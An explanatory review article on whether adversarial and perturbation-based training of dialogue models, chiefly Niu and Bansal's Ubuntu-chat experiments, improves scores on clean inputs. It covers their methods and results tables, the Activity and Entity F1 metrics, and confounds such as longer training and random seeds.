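# Does Training Dialogue Models on Perturbed Inputs Improve Their Performance on Clean Inputs?

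## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

A dialogue model is a program that produces the next reply in a conversation. Developers train it on recorded conversations and test it on different ones. Adversarial training means deliberately altering training messages, for instance by swapping two words, so that the model copes better when users make similar mistakes. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, reported that dialogue models trained this way also did better on unaltered messages.

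If the claim holds up, it is useful, because altered training data can be very easy to produce. For example, a short script can scramble any number of messages. The claim is also surprising given results in computer vision, where adversarial training has often made models worse on ordinary inputs, as Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*.

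### From a conversation to a reply

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) define the task in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* as generating a response *y*, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁ to *y*_T, from a dialogue history *x*. In models of that period, one neural network, the encoder, turned the history into a list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, used that list to give every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming first in the reply. The program picked a word, added it to the reply, computed new probabilities for the next word, and repeated this until it produced an end marker. Current chat models have a different internal design but run the same loop, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The user's prompt takes the place of the dialogue history, and developers further train the model on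 instructions paired with suitable responses.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Likelihood training adjusts them to make the replies people gave in the recorded conversations more probable. The training program does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is about 0.7; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next examples.

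A known weakness of likelihood training in dialogue is that it treats the one recorded reply as the target, though many others might have worked as well. Li and colleagues blame likelihood training for dull, generic and repetitive replies.

A neural network computes with numbers, so it represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, start with a toy version that counts how often a word appears near "a", "computer" and "pie". In their tiny sample, "cherry" is [1, 0, 1], "strawberry" is [0, 0, 2] and "digital" is [0, 1, 0], so the two fruits resemble each other more than either resembles "digital". Real models learn the numbers during training and use many more of them. Most of the dialogue models that Serban, Klinger and colleagues (2016) built for *Multiresolution Recurrent Neural Networks*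 used 300 per word. An input can therefore be perturbed either by changing its words or by keeping the words and slightly changing their embeddings.

### Clean inputs and three kinds of "adversarial training"

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input's words or embeddings. A clean input is one left as it stands in the original test data, so it can still contain errors. Niu and Bansal ran their main experiments on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a large collection of chat logs in which users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other with technical problems. People type carelessly in chat rooms, and one message that Serban and colleagues reproduce contains the word "undersatnd". A model trained on scrambled text might therefore do better on clean inputs because some of them are already scrambled, which is roughly the explanation Niu and Bansal offer.

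Adversarial training is training on perturbed inputs, but researchers use the name for procedures that differ a good deal.

In the rule-based kind, a program edits the messages by fixed rules that do not depend on the model being trained. One of Niu and Bansal's rules, Random Swap, exchanges neighbouring words, at most one pair for every four words in an utterance. The training program then pairs the edited message with the original human reply and applies ordinary likelihood training.

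Worst-case training instead tailors the perturbation to the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formula, for image classifiers. For a training set of *n* examples it comes to:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For the *i*-th training example, with input *x*ᵢ and correct answer *y*ᵢ, the inner maximization finds the perturbation δ in an allowed set 𝒮 that makes the current model's loss *L* as large as possible. For images, 𝒮 might permit a change to every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by more than some tiny amount. The outer minimization finds the parameters θ that make the average of these worst losses over all *n* examples as small as possible. If 𝒮 contained only "no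 change", the formula would describe ordinary training.

Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it. They start from a random point in 𝒮, compute the direction in which the loss rises, take a small step that way, move the result back into 𝒮 if it falls outside, and repeat. Then they update the parameters as though the perturbed input were a normal training example. These small steps can't be applied directly to text, because you can't add 0.01 to the word "install" as you can to a pixel's brightness. Liu, Cheng and colleagues therefore add δ to the embeddings.

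Random Swap follows a fixed recipe to make random edits, which may be harmless. Min-max training searches for the most damaging change it can find within the limits, and repeats the search as the model improves. A gain on clean inputs from one procedure is therefore at best indirect evidence about the other.

Li and colleagues use "adversarial training" in yet another sense. The adversary is a second network, the discriminator, which they train to tell human replies from machine-made ones. They reward the dialogue model for replies that the discriminator classifies as human. Their method also produced better replies than ordinary likelihood training, but it doesn't alter the dialogue history, so the result doesn't show whether perturbed inputs help.

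### Edits that should change the reply, and edits that should not

Niu and Bansal sort their perturbations by how a good model should respond. A Should-Not-Change perturbation keeps the meaning, so the reply should stay suitable. For example, Random Swap turns "I don't want you to go" into "I don't want to you go", which a reader can still understand. A model that no longer replies suitably after such an edit shows over-sensitivity. A Should-Change perturbation alters the meaning, so the reply should differ, as when "You need to install Ubuntu" becomes "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". A model that still gives the same reply shows over-stability.

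The model can learn directly from the recorded reply after a Should-Not-Change edit, because that reply is still right, but a Should-Change edit makes the reply wrong, and training the model to give it would do harm. For Should-Change edits, Niu and Bansal keep the ordinary likelihood loss on the unaltered message and add a penalty. The penalty applies unless the recorded reply is more probable, by a set margin, after the original message than after the altered one. The model therefore still sees clean inputs throughout this form of adversarial training, and any gain on clean inputs should be interpreted with that in mind.

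### Which comparison the claim is about

With two ways to train and two ways to test, there are four combinations.

| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal training** | The baseline | How much the perturbation hurts an unprepared model |
| **Adversarial training** | The combination the claim concerns | How well the model copes after practice |

The claim is that training a dialogue model on perturbed inputs improves its performance on clean inputs. The improvement is measured by the clean gain, which is the model's score on clean inputs minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained without perturbation. Most work on adversarial training focuses instead on scores on perturbed inputs, where an improvement means that the model has become more robust.

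Scores on clean and perturbed inputs can move in opposite directions. Suppose a normally trained model scores 6.0 on clean inputs and 5.0 on perturbed ones, and with adversarial training it scores 5.8 and 5.7. The model is more robust, but its clean score has fallen by 0.2. A paper that reported only the 0.7-point improvement on perturbed inputs would provide no evidence about whether the training helps on clean ones.

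### Activity F1 and Entity F1

The scores in the 2018 experiments come from two measures that Serban and colleagues devised for the Ubuntu chats. Both compare the model's reply with the reference, the reply a person gave. Activity F1 covers verbs, using a hand-made list of 192 activities such as "install" and "download", together with their synonyms, inflections and common misspellings. Entity F1 covers technical things, using a list of 3,115 names gathered mostly from software catalogues and Linux websites. A program extracts the listed items from both replies, drops repeats, and measures the overlap.

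Say the reference is "Open synaptic, install firefox and reboot" (Synaptic is a program for installing software), and the model replies "Try to install firefox again". The reference contains the activities *open*, *install* and *reboot*; the reply contains *try* and *install*. One of the reply's two activities is in the reference, which gives a precision of 1/2. The reply covers one of the reference's three, a recall of 1/3. F1 combines them:

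$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\frac12\times\frac13}{\frac12+\frac13}=0.4$$

For entities, the reply has only *firefox* where the reference has *synaptic* and *firefox*, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is about 0.67. Papers multiply these figures by 100. Real averages are far lower than the 40 and 67 in this example. VHRED, the main dialogue model in Niu and Bansal's experiments, scored 4.63 for activities and 2.53 for entities in earlier tests by Serban and colleagues, which means the typical reply matched almost nothing in the reference.

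Some of those misses are good replies. If the user's real trouble is a dead network connection, "Is the machine online at all?" may be the most helpful reply possible, but it scores zero on both measures because it shares no listed verb or name with the reference. Conversely, "Don't open synaptic, install firefox or reboot" would get full marks even though it advises the opposite of the reference. The lists are also broader than the word "technical" suggests. "Thank" and "go" count as activities, and "tree" and "john" count as entities because software packages often have everyday names.

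Any metric that compares a reply with a single reference can penalize a reasonable reply for being different. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines, the model's reply accepts, and the model scores zero on BLEU, a widely used metric that counts shared runs of words. The paper also compares BLEU and several similar metrics with human ratings of replies. On the Ubuntu chats, the rank correlations were near zero, between about −0.14 and 0.12, while the correlation between two groups of human judges was 0.96.

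They did not test Activity F1 or Entity F1, which appeared a few months later, and a measure built around the content of technical advice may well do better. Serban and colleagues thought so after inspecting the extracted verbs and names by hand, but their human ratings are less encouraging. When they gave a standard dialogue model extra information about the activities and entities earlier in the chat, its Activity F1 rose from 4.34 to 5.46, but its average relevance rating fell from 1.01 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 4. A newer model of theirs reached an Activity F1 of 11.43, more than double the standard model's, but its relevance rating was hardly any higher, at 1.04. There were only five raters, so the fall may be noise. Still, these results make it hard to treat an extra point of Activity F1 as proof of better replies.

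### What a fair test would look like

A higher score on clean inputs supports the claim only if the perturbations raised it. The model trained on perturbed inputs and the model it is compared with should therefore have the same design, learn from the same conversations, and train for the same length of time. Training time is easy to get wrong. For the Should-Not-Change edits, Niu and Bansal trained an already trained model further on perturbed messages, rather than training each model from scratch, which would have taken days. Their released code also restarts from a saved point. The right control is the same saved model, trained further for the same length of time on unaltered messages.

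Liu, Cheng and colleagues applied worst-case (adversarial) perturbations while training BERT, a language model that other researchers adapt to many tasks. On a reading-comprehension test, standard BERT scored 88.5 and the adversarially trained version scored 90.8. But adversarial steps take longer to compute, so they also trained a standard BERT for roughly the same total time, which scored 89.6. Extra training therefore accounted for almost half of the apparent 2.3-point gain.

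A difference in scores could also arise by chance. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and Random Swap adds random choices of its own. A number called the seed fixes all of these, and two runs that differ only in their seeds will end with somewhat different scores. A convincing experiment repeats both kinds of training with several seeds and shows that the gap between their scores exceeds the usual variation between seeds. A significance test on one pair of trained models can't show this. The bootstrap test that Niu and Bansal used estimates how much a difference might change with another sample of test conversations, not with another training run.

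The test conversations must be clean, and the developers must not have used them to decide when to stop training or which version to report. Finally, a higher score must correspond to replies that people would consider better. Given the doubts about Activity F1, that means asking people to compare replies without knowing which model produced each one. For technical support, the choice of judges also matters, because someone who has never used Linux can tell whether a reply is fluent and on topic, but not whether the command in it would work.

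## What did the original experiments on Ubuntu support chats find?

Niu and Bansal tested two Ubuntu dialogue models, and both scored higher on clean inputs when trained on edits that kept a message's meaning. F1 rose by about 0.1 to 0.8 points, from starting scores near 6 for activities and 3.5 for entities. Training on edits that changed the meaning helped one model and made no significant difference to the other.

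### The conversations

In *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) built their collection from the logs of public chat rooms. A room could have as many as 20 conversations running at once, so they first had to separate the messages by conversation. Users usually start a reply with the name of the person they are answering. A program used those names to pair people up, then searched the previous three minutes for the question that started the exchange. This produced 930,000 two-person conversations with 7.1 million messages, averaging about eight turns per conversation and ten words per message. If three people answered the same question, the program made three conversations, so some questions appear more than once.

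Niu and Bansal used a version of the Ubuntu corpus that Serban and colleagues had processed, with about half a million conversations. It keeps the 20,000 most frequent words and replaces every other word with the same placeholder. This matters because the chats are full of package names, website addresses and typing mistakes. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) lists unfamiliar words and typos among the main difficulties of the corpus. In one clean input, a user asks how to get "that **unknown** space back", where the placeholder replaces the word that would explain the question.

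### VHRED and Reranking-RL

The main model, VHRED, is a design by Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*. An encoder network reads each message word by word and turns it into a vector (a list of numbers). A second network reads those vectors in order and keeps a running summary of the conversation. A decoder then writes the reply. What sets VHRED apart is a random draw between the summary and the reply:

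$$z_n\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(w_1,\dots,w_{n-1}),\;\Sigma(w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})\bigr)$$

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ₋₁ are the messages so far, and *z*ₙ is a vector drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The summary of the conversation determines the distribution's centre μ and spread Σ. The decoder writes the whole *n*-th message using the summary and *z*ₙ. *z*ₙ is meant to determine something general about the reply, such as its topic or sentiment, before the decoder picks any words. Because *z*ₙ is random in the original design, the same trained model can give different replies to the same message.

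In the original training, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues already added some noise by randomly removing 25% of the words fed to the decoder, partly so that the model would use *z*ₙ. This alters the reply but not the dialogue history, so it doesn't count as a perturbed input here.

Niu and Bansal rebuilt VHRED and added attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder give some words in the history more weight than others. They also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, whereas the original kept five candidate replies as it decoded. Their version scored 5.94 on Activity F1 and 3.52 on Entity F1, against 4.63 and 2.53 for the original. The gain of 1.31 points in Activity F1 was larger than any kind of perturbed training later added. Attention probably accounts for some of the difference between the two versions. *Mask & Focus* (2020), a later paper on the same corpus,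 reports scores of 4.86 and 2.44 for VHRED's simpler predecessor with attention, compared with the 4.34 and 2.22 that Serban and colleagues had measured without it.

The second model, Reranking-RL, is meant to avoid dull replies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) noted that replies like "I don't know" are common in the training data and can follow almost any message. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program generates replies, computes a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce those with high rewards. Their reward combined measures of how easy the reply is to answer, whether it adds information, and whether it fits the conversation.

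Niu and Bansal kept the approach but used a simpler reward. The model writes a reply *G* to a message. The program then swaps in a random message *S*_R from the training set and computes

$$\text{reward}=-\log P(G\mid S_R)$$

A reply that would fit equally well after a random message is probably generic. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.1 after the random message, its reward is about 2.3, while a specific instruction with a probability of 0.0001 gets about 9.2. This reward alone would also favor nonsense, which is improbable after any message, but the training combines it with the ordinary likelihood loss. Reranking-RL scored 5.67 and 3.73 before any training on perturbed inputs.

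### Seven ways to edit a message

The first five edits below are Should-Not-Change perturbations, and the last two are Should-Change. Most of the examples come from the Ubuntu chats and are rougher than the sentences usually used to illustrate these edits.

| Edit | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random Swap | Exchanges neighbouring words, at most one pair per four words | "save your ubuntu files" → "your save ubuntu and files" |
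| Stopword Dropout | Deletes up to eight very common words per turn | "try to get a broadcom 43xx chip" → "try get broadcom 43xx chip" |
| Data-level Paraphrasing | Replaces words and phrases using the most reliable entries in PPDB 2.0, a paraphrase database | "should install winetricks" → "ought installs winetricks" |
| Generative-level Paraphrasing | Rewrites each message once, using a neural network trained on 5 million paraphrase pairs | "you may need to create a new volume" → "you should create a new volume" |
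| Grammar Errors | Puts back mistakes that editors had corrected in 9,919 journal articles; also reduces verbs and nouns to their basic forms | "decent hardware" → "descent hardwares" |
| Add Negation | Negates the first verb in each message | "suggest you reinstall grub" → "suggest you don't reinstall grub" |
| Antonym | Reverses the first verb, adjective or adverb that has an antonym | "depends on the fs" → "depends off the fs" |

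The program only inserts words from the model's vocabulary, since any other word would turn into the placeholder. For Stopword Dropout, Niu and Bansal also did not delete pronouns, verbs, "not" or question words such as "who" and "why", because removing them tends to make a message confusing.

Even so, the two categories describe what the edits are supposed to do, and individual edits sometimes fail to do it. The rewriting network turned "thanks, any idea on options to fix?" into "you don't know about options to fix?", which means something different. Crowd workers gave 100 of its rewrites an average of 3.26 on a five-point scale, close to the 3.54 they gave pairs from its training data. Antonym edits, which are supposed to change the meaning, sometimes leave it intact. A sensible reader would take "Depends off the fs" (the file system) for a typo and answer as before.

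### How the training worked

For each Should-Not-Change edit, Niu and Bansal took a trained model and trained it further on edited histories paired with the original human replies, using the ordinary likelihood loss. They also trained VHRED on all five edits combined.

Should-Change edits need the penalty that came up earlier. With *s*ᵢ for the original history, *a*ᵢ for the altered one and *t*ᵢ for the recorded reply, the loss is

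$$L=-\sum_i\log P(t_i\mid s_i)+\alpha\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;M+\log P(t_i\mid a_i)-\log P(t_i\mid s_i)\bigr)$$

The first sum is the usual likelihood loss on unaltered inputs, and the second is the penalty, called the max-margin loss. Niu and Bansal set the margin *M* to 0.1 and the weight α to 1.0. The margin applies to log probabilities, so a reply avoids the penalty if it is at least about 10.5% more probable after the original history than after the altered one. Suppose a reply has a probability of 0.020 after the original history. If its probability after the altered history is 0.010, there is no penalty. If it is 0.019, the log probabilities differ by only about 0.05, and the penalty is the remaining 0.05.

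The formula in their paper has no minus sign in front of the first sum. This is almost certainly a misprint, because minimising the formula as written would make the recorded replies less probable.

The penalty also had little to correct in a well-trained model, which already assigns a higher probability to the recorded reply after the history it belongs to. Training from scratch would avoid this, but was too slow. Niu and Bansal instead replaced *t*ᵢ in the penalty with *g*ᵢ, the model's own greedy reply to the original history. They reasoned that these replies act as fresh training examples and keep changing as the model learns. The penalty can still apply to *g*ᵢ, even though the model picks it for being probable after *s*ᵢ, because an over-stable model gives much the same reply to the original and perturbed histories. That reply is then about equally probable after either.

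### Scores on clean inputs

All scores below are for unaltered test messages. An asterisk marks a difference from the model's own baseline, in the first row, that is significant at the 5% level.

| Edit used in training | VHRED Activity F1 | VHRED Entity F1 | Reranking-RL Activity F1 | Reranking-RL Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5.94 | 3.52 | 5.67 | 3.73 |
| Random Swap | 6.42* | 3.74* | 6.36* | 4.39* |
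| Stopword Dropout | 6.29* | 3.71* | – | – |
| Data-level Paraphrasing | 6.32* | 3.87* | 5.79* | 3.87* |
| Generative-level Paraphrasing | 6.11* | 3.66* | 5.86* | 3.90* |
| Grammar Errors | 6.05 | 3.69* | 5.93* | 4.04* |
| All five combined | 6.74* | 3.97* | – | – |
| Add Negation | 6.07 | 3.46 | 6.10* | 3.93* |
| Antonym | 5.98 | 3.56 | 5.80* | 3.71 |

Twenty-two of the 28 differences are significant, and all 22 are increases. A 5% test would produce far fewer by chance if the edits had no effect, although each model's gains are all measured against the same baseline run. Combined training gave VHRED its largest gain on clean inputs, 0.80 points in Activity F1 and 0.45 in Entity F1, each about 13% of the baseline. It scored significantly higher than each edit used alone on both measures, except that its Entity F1 was not significantly different from that of Data-level Paraphrasing.

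The Should-Change edits improved clean performance less. On VHRED, neither Add Negation nor Antonym produced a significant gain on clean inputs. On Reranking-RL, Add Negation raised both scores, while Antonym raised only the activity score. To check whether the penalty alone could explain such gains, Niu and Bansal replaced the altered messages with random ones and found no significant change.

VHRED learned from training with Add Negation but failed to improve here. Its Activity F1 on negated messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01 after the training. A fall is the aim because the recorded reply no longer fits a negated message, but it shows only that the model moved away from that reply, and the new one can still be useless. For example, before the training, VHRED gave the same answer to the suggestion to reinstall GRUB (the program that starts the operating system) and to its negated version.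 Afterwards, it answered the negated version with "I don't know how to do that" twice, joined by "but".

The edits that hurt the original VHRED most were not the most useful ones to train on. Generative-level Paraphrasing did the most damage, cutting the model's Activity F1 from 5.94 to 4.25, but training on it brought a gain of only 0.17 on clean inputs. Random Swap did not lower the original model's Activity F1, and training on it brought the largest gain of any single edit, 0.48.

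Scrambling the test messages significantly raised the untrained VHRED's Activity F1, from 5.94 to 6.10, and deleting stopwords raised the untrained Reranking-RL's Entity F1 from 3.73 to 4.09. The edits probably changed which verbs and names appeared in the replies, rather than helping either model understand users better. If so, a change of 0.2 or 0.3 points can be statistically significant without meaning much, and several of the gains on clean inputs are no larger than that. The gains from Random Swap and from the combined training are harder to dismiss this way.

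The table has a gap for Reranking-RL because Niu and Bansal judged the model robust to Stopword Dropout and did not train it on that edit, although its Activity F1 had fallen significantly, to 5.51. They did train VHRED on Random Swap, despite judging it robust to that edit. They report combined training only for VHRED.

The paper's sample replies don't help much in judging the gains on clean inputs, because none of them shows an adversarially trained model answering a clean message. For each edit, Niu and Bansal show the normal model's replies to both the original and altered messages, but the adversarially trained model's reply only to the altered one.

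They describe the combined model as a new state of the art for the task, which is doubtful. Their baseline figures come from a table in which Serban and colleagues also list two models that plan the content of a reply before writing it. One reached an Activity F1 of 11.43 and the other an Entity F1 of 6.31, well above 6.74 and 3.97 respectively. Those models had an advantage because they learned to predict lists of activities or nouns directly, which is what the metrics measure. The gain on clean inputs still holds, because it comes from comparing VHRED trained with and without perturbed inputs.

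Niu and Bansal also tried to make VHRED more robust without training it on perturbed inputs. They split rare words into common pieces, so that "cakes" becomes "cake" and "s", which cut the vocabulary to 5,121 items. On inputs with grammar errors, this model scored 5.86 and 3.54, against 5.60 and 3.09 for the standard VHRED. On clean inputs, its scores of 5.99 and 3.66 were not statistically different from the baseline's, so becoming more robust to this one kind of error brought no clear gain on clean inputs.

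### The mutual-friend game

Niu and Bansal also ran tests on a quite different task, CoCoA (Collaborative Communicating Agents). In *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) gave two players separate lists of friends, with details such as each friend's school, employer and hobbies. Exactly one friend is on both lists, and the players chat until they both select that person. The researchers collected about 9,000 successful games between people and used roughly four fifths of them to train a model called DynoNet, which stores its list as a network of linked facts and updates the network when a school or company comes up in the chat.

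None of the Ubuntu edits that had worked against the other models affected DynoNet. To find out why, Niu and Bansal had two copies of DynoNet play each other while a program altered their messages much more heavily.

| Messages between the two copies | Games completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94% | 16.06 |
| Random words | 82% | 22.87 |
| Random words, but names, schools and other entities kept | 95% | 17.19 |
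| Entities replaced with misleading ones | 77% | 24.11 |

With everything but the entities randomised, the two copies of DynoNet did as well as before. The difference between 94% and 95% is not meaningful, particularly as DynoNet picks its words partly at random and He and colleagues had measured 96% for unaltered messages. DynoNet was evidently making little use of words other than the entities. Even with no meaningful messages, the copies finished 82% of games, because each can see the other's selections and both can keep guessing.

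This task involved no adversarial training, so it provides no evidence on whether such training improves performance on clean inputs. Niu and Bansal explain that the max-margin loss would have been pointless or harmful. After random words, any sensible reply is already extremely improbable, so the penalty would be zero and the model would barely change. Training on misleading entities would teach each copy to ignore its partner's mention of an item whenever that item is on its own list, and those mentions are the clues it needs.

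That reasoning doesn't rule out training on Random Swap or the other Should-Not-Change edits, because that training uses ordinary likelihood loss. These edits had no effect on DynoNet in testing, but Random Swap didn't lower VHRED's activity score in testing either, and training VHRED on it still helped. A model that ignores most words may have had little to gain. The 2018 evidence for better performance on clean inputs comes from two models and one collection of chats.

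### Letting a program choose the edits

The combined training left open which mixture of edits works best. In *Automatically Learning Data Augmentation Policies for Dialogue Tasks*, Niu and Bansal (2019) used a second neural network, the controller, to choose the mixture. They adapted this method from image recognition, where *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) had used a controller to choose among edits such as rotating a picture or changing its colours. Training on the chosen edits cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from the previous best of 2.1% to 1.5%. These error rates were measured on ordinary test photographs, so the training improved performance on clean inputs.

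For dialogue, the controller chose from 12 edits. Niu and Bansal kept Random Swap and Data-level Paraphrasing, divided Stopword Dropout into seven edits by type of word, and divided Grammar Errors into noun and verb errors. They added Stammer, which repeats words, and dropped Generative-level Paraphrasing because it offers only one rewrite per message and has no adjustable strength.

The controller's output is a policy made up of four sub-policies, each with two edits applied in order. For every edit, it chooses the type, the maximum number of changes (1 to 4), and the probability of applying it (0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1). With eight edits per policy, there are

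$$(12\times4\times10)^{8}\approx2.8\times10^{21}$$

possible policies. Take the sub-policy "paraphrase up to two words with probability 0.7, then add one grammar error with probability 0.4". It makes both edits to 28% of inputs, only the first to 42%, only the second to 12%, and neither to the remaining 18%.

The search repeats four steps:

1. The controller generates a policy, one choice at a time.
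2. The program edits the training conversations according to that policy, picking one of the four sub-policies at random for each input.
3. VHRED restarts from its saved, fully trained state and trains for one epoch (one pass through the edited data).
4. The program measures both F1 scores on validation conversations, which are separate from the training and test sets, and uses them to update the controller.

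The reward *R* in the last step is Activity F1 plus 1.69 times Entity F1. The factor is the ratio of the two baseline scores, 5.94 to 3.52, so that both count equally. The update follows a standard reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\phi J\approx(R-b)\sum_{k=1}^{24}\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

Here φ stands for the controller's parameters, *J* for the expected reward, *c*₁ to *c*₂₄ for the 24 choices that make up a policy, and π for the probabilities the controller gave them. The baseline *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. The update makes a policy's choices more probable if its reward is above that average and less probable if it is below. The search took three days on six graphics processors.

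Niu and Bansal tried two controllers. The input-agnostic one produces policies without using the conversation. The input-aware one takes the conversation as input, so it can avoid, for example, policies that delete a type of word that isn't there. For comparison, they trained VHRED on a hand-designed mix of edits, applying each in turn for one epoch.

| Training | Activity F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
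| No perturbation | 5.94 | 3.52 |
| Hand-designed mix (2019) | 6.53 | 3.79 |
| Input-agnostic controller | 7.02 | 4.00 |
| Input-aware controller | 7.04 | 3.90 |

All three kinds of perturbed training beat the baseline at the 1% significance level. The input-agnostic controller also beat the hand-designed mix on both measures, while the input-aware controller beat it only on activities. Having the controller read the conversation first brought no clear advantage.

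The improvement over hand-designed edits is smaller when measured against the 2018 results, where the combined training scored 6.74 for activities and 3.97 for entities. The input-agnostic controller beats those scores by 0.28 and 0.03 points, while the input-aware controller is slightly behind on entities. The two hand-designed mixes were probably different, since the list of edits had changed. Still, their activity scores differ by 0.21, which gives some idea of how much results can vary between two versions of much the same experiment.

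Niu and Bansal also describe the final step inconsistently. In one place they say they used the best policy to train VHRED from scratch, and in another they say they trained the final model for one epoch, apparently from the saved state. The second description fits better with the rest of their procedure.

The controller optimises for perturbations that raise Activity F1 and Entity F1 on clean validation conversations, and the scores on separate test conversations suggest that it succeeded in finding them. But it can also exploit any weakness in the two metrics. A policy that led VHRED to mention common verbs and package names more often could earn a high reward whether or not the advice improved.

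The best policies varied, but all three that Niu and Bansal list include Random Swap. They also edited inputs fairly lightly. The probabilities in the first policy imply that about 35% of inputs are left unedited. The hand-designed mix always applies its edits, so some of the controller's advantage may have come from leaving more of the training data unedited.

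## Were the perturbations the cause of the higher scores?

The perturbations probably caused the larger gains on VHRED, but Niu and Bansal did not report the experiment that would confirm or rule this out. Every model they trained on perturbed inputs also trained for longer than the baseline, and they give a single score for each kind of training. Longer training or luck could account for many of the gains of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

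### Longer training

Niu and Bansal don't say how many extra epochs they trained the saved models on perturbed messages, and they don't report training any saved model for as long on unaltered messages. Some of the gain might therefore have come simply from training longer.

That seems to have happened in another area of language research. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, suspected that many reported benefits of editing training sentences came from stopping the baseline too early. They trained BERT to classify short texts, such as film reviews, from only 10 or 20 labelled examples. They stopped training after 50 epochs without improvement, whereas some earlier researchers had stopped after as few as 3. They also tuned the baseline's settings more carefully. Without any edited sentences, accuracy on film reviews was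 60.6%, compared with 52.9% in earlier work.

They then compared adding edited sentences to the training data with adding copies of the original ones. Starting from 20 examples, BERT averaged 56.6 across five tasks with no additions, 57.8 with random word edits (including swaps and deletions), and 57.6 with copies. Adding new examples instead raised the average to 70.7. In another test, they had no validation data for deciding when to stop training, so they trained for a random number of epochs. In that test, word edits raised the average from 47.9 to 49.1, while copies raised it to 49.6.

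VHRED differs from the models Piedboeuf and Langlais tested. It learned from about half a million conversations rather than 20 sentences, and it writes replies instead of choosing a label. It is also a recurrent network, a type they caution they did not test. Their result makes longer training a serious alternative explanation for VHRED's gain, but it doesn't show how much of the gain is due to longer training.

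The best evidence against that explanation is the control experiment in which Niu and Bansal replaced the altered histories with random ones to test the max-margin penalty. Neither VHRED nor Reranking-RL changed significantly.

This control also partly tests for the effect of longer training, because the loss still includes the ordinary likelihood term on unaltered conversations. A specific reply is usually much less probable after an unrelated history, so the penalty would often be zero and the model would mostly get extra training on those unaltered conversations.

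The 2018 paper gives no scores for the control, but the main results suggest how large a change could be without reaching significance. For VHRED's Activity F1, a rise of 0.13 was not significant and a rise of 0.16 was. If the same threshold applied, the control raised the score by no more than about 0.15, whereas Random Swap raised it by 0.48.

The Should-Change results for VHRED suggest the same conclusion. Those models were also trained further with the likelihood loss on clean inputs, and their Activity F1 rose by only 0.13 with Add Negation and 0.04 with Antonym. Reranking-RL is harder to interpret, because Add Negation raised its Activity F1 by 0.43. The random-input control suggests that longer training wasn't the reason, but without its scores it's hard to be sure.

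Neither check fully replaces the missing baseline. The penalty may have cancelled out some benefit of the extra training, and the control may have run for fewer epochs than the Random Swap model.

Longer training could also have inflated the combined model's gain of 0.80. Niu and Bansal (2019) describe the earlier combined training as going through the edits one after another, which could mean up to five times as much extra training as for a single edit. But their results suggest that more training was not the main advantage. The hand-designed mix reached 6.53 after five epochs, one per edit, while the best automatically chosen mix reached 7.02, apparently after a single epoch.

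Anyone with the data could run the missing comparison, because the training command in Niu and Bansal's released code accepts "normal_inputs" as a strategy and lets the user set the epoch to restart from. The instructions omit the number of epochs to train for and the random seed. There is no known independent replication of the 2018 experiments.

### Luck in a single run

The bootstrap test behind the asterisks in the 2018 results resamples only the test conversations, so it leaves out variation between training runs, which can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports three training runs, differing only in the seed, of a language model that reasons in Greek. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. The usual margin of error, which covers only the choice of the test's 1,000 questions, was 3.4 points either way.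 Similarly, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that retraining image generators changed a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as generating a new set of images did.

A different seed can even turn a gain into a loss. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studies methods where a language model learns from its own answers. One method, based on majority voting, raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. Another method, STaR, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with all three seeds.

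These figures may overstate the problem for VHRED. The adversarially trained models probably all started from the saved baseline. If so, they shared any chance effects of its original training, and only the further training could add new ones.

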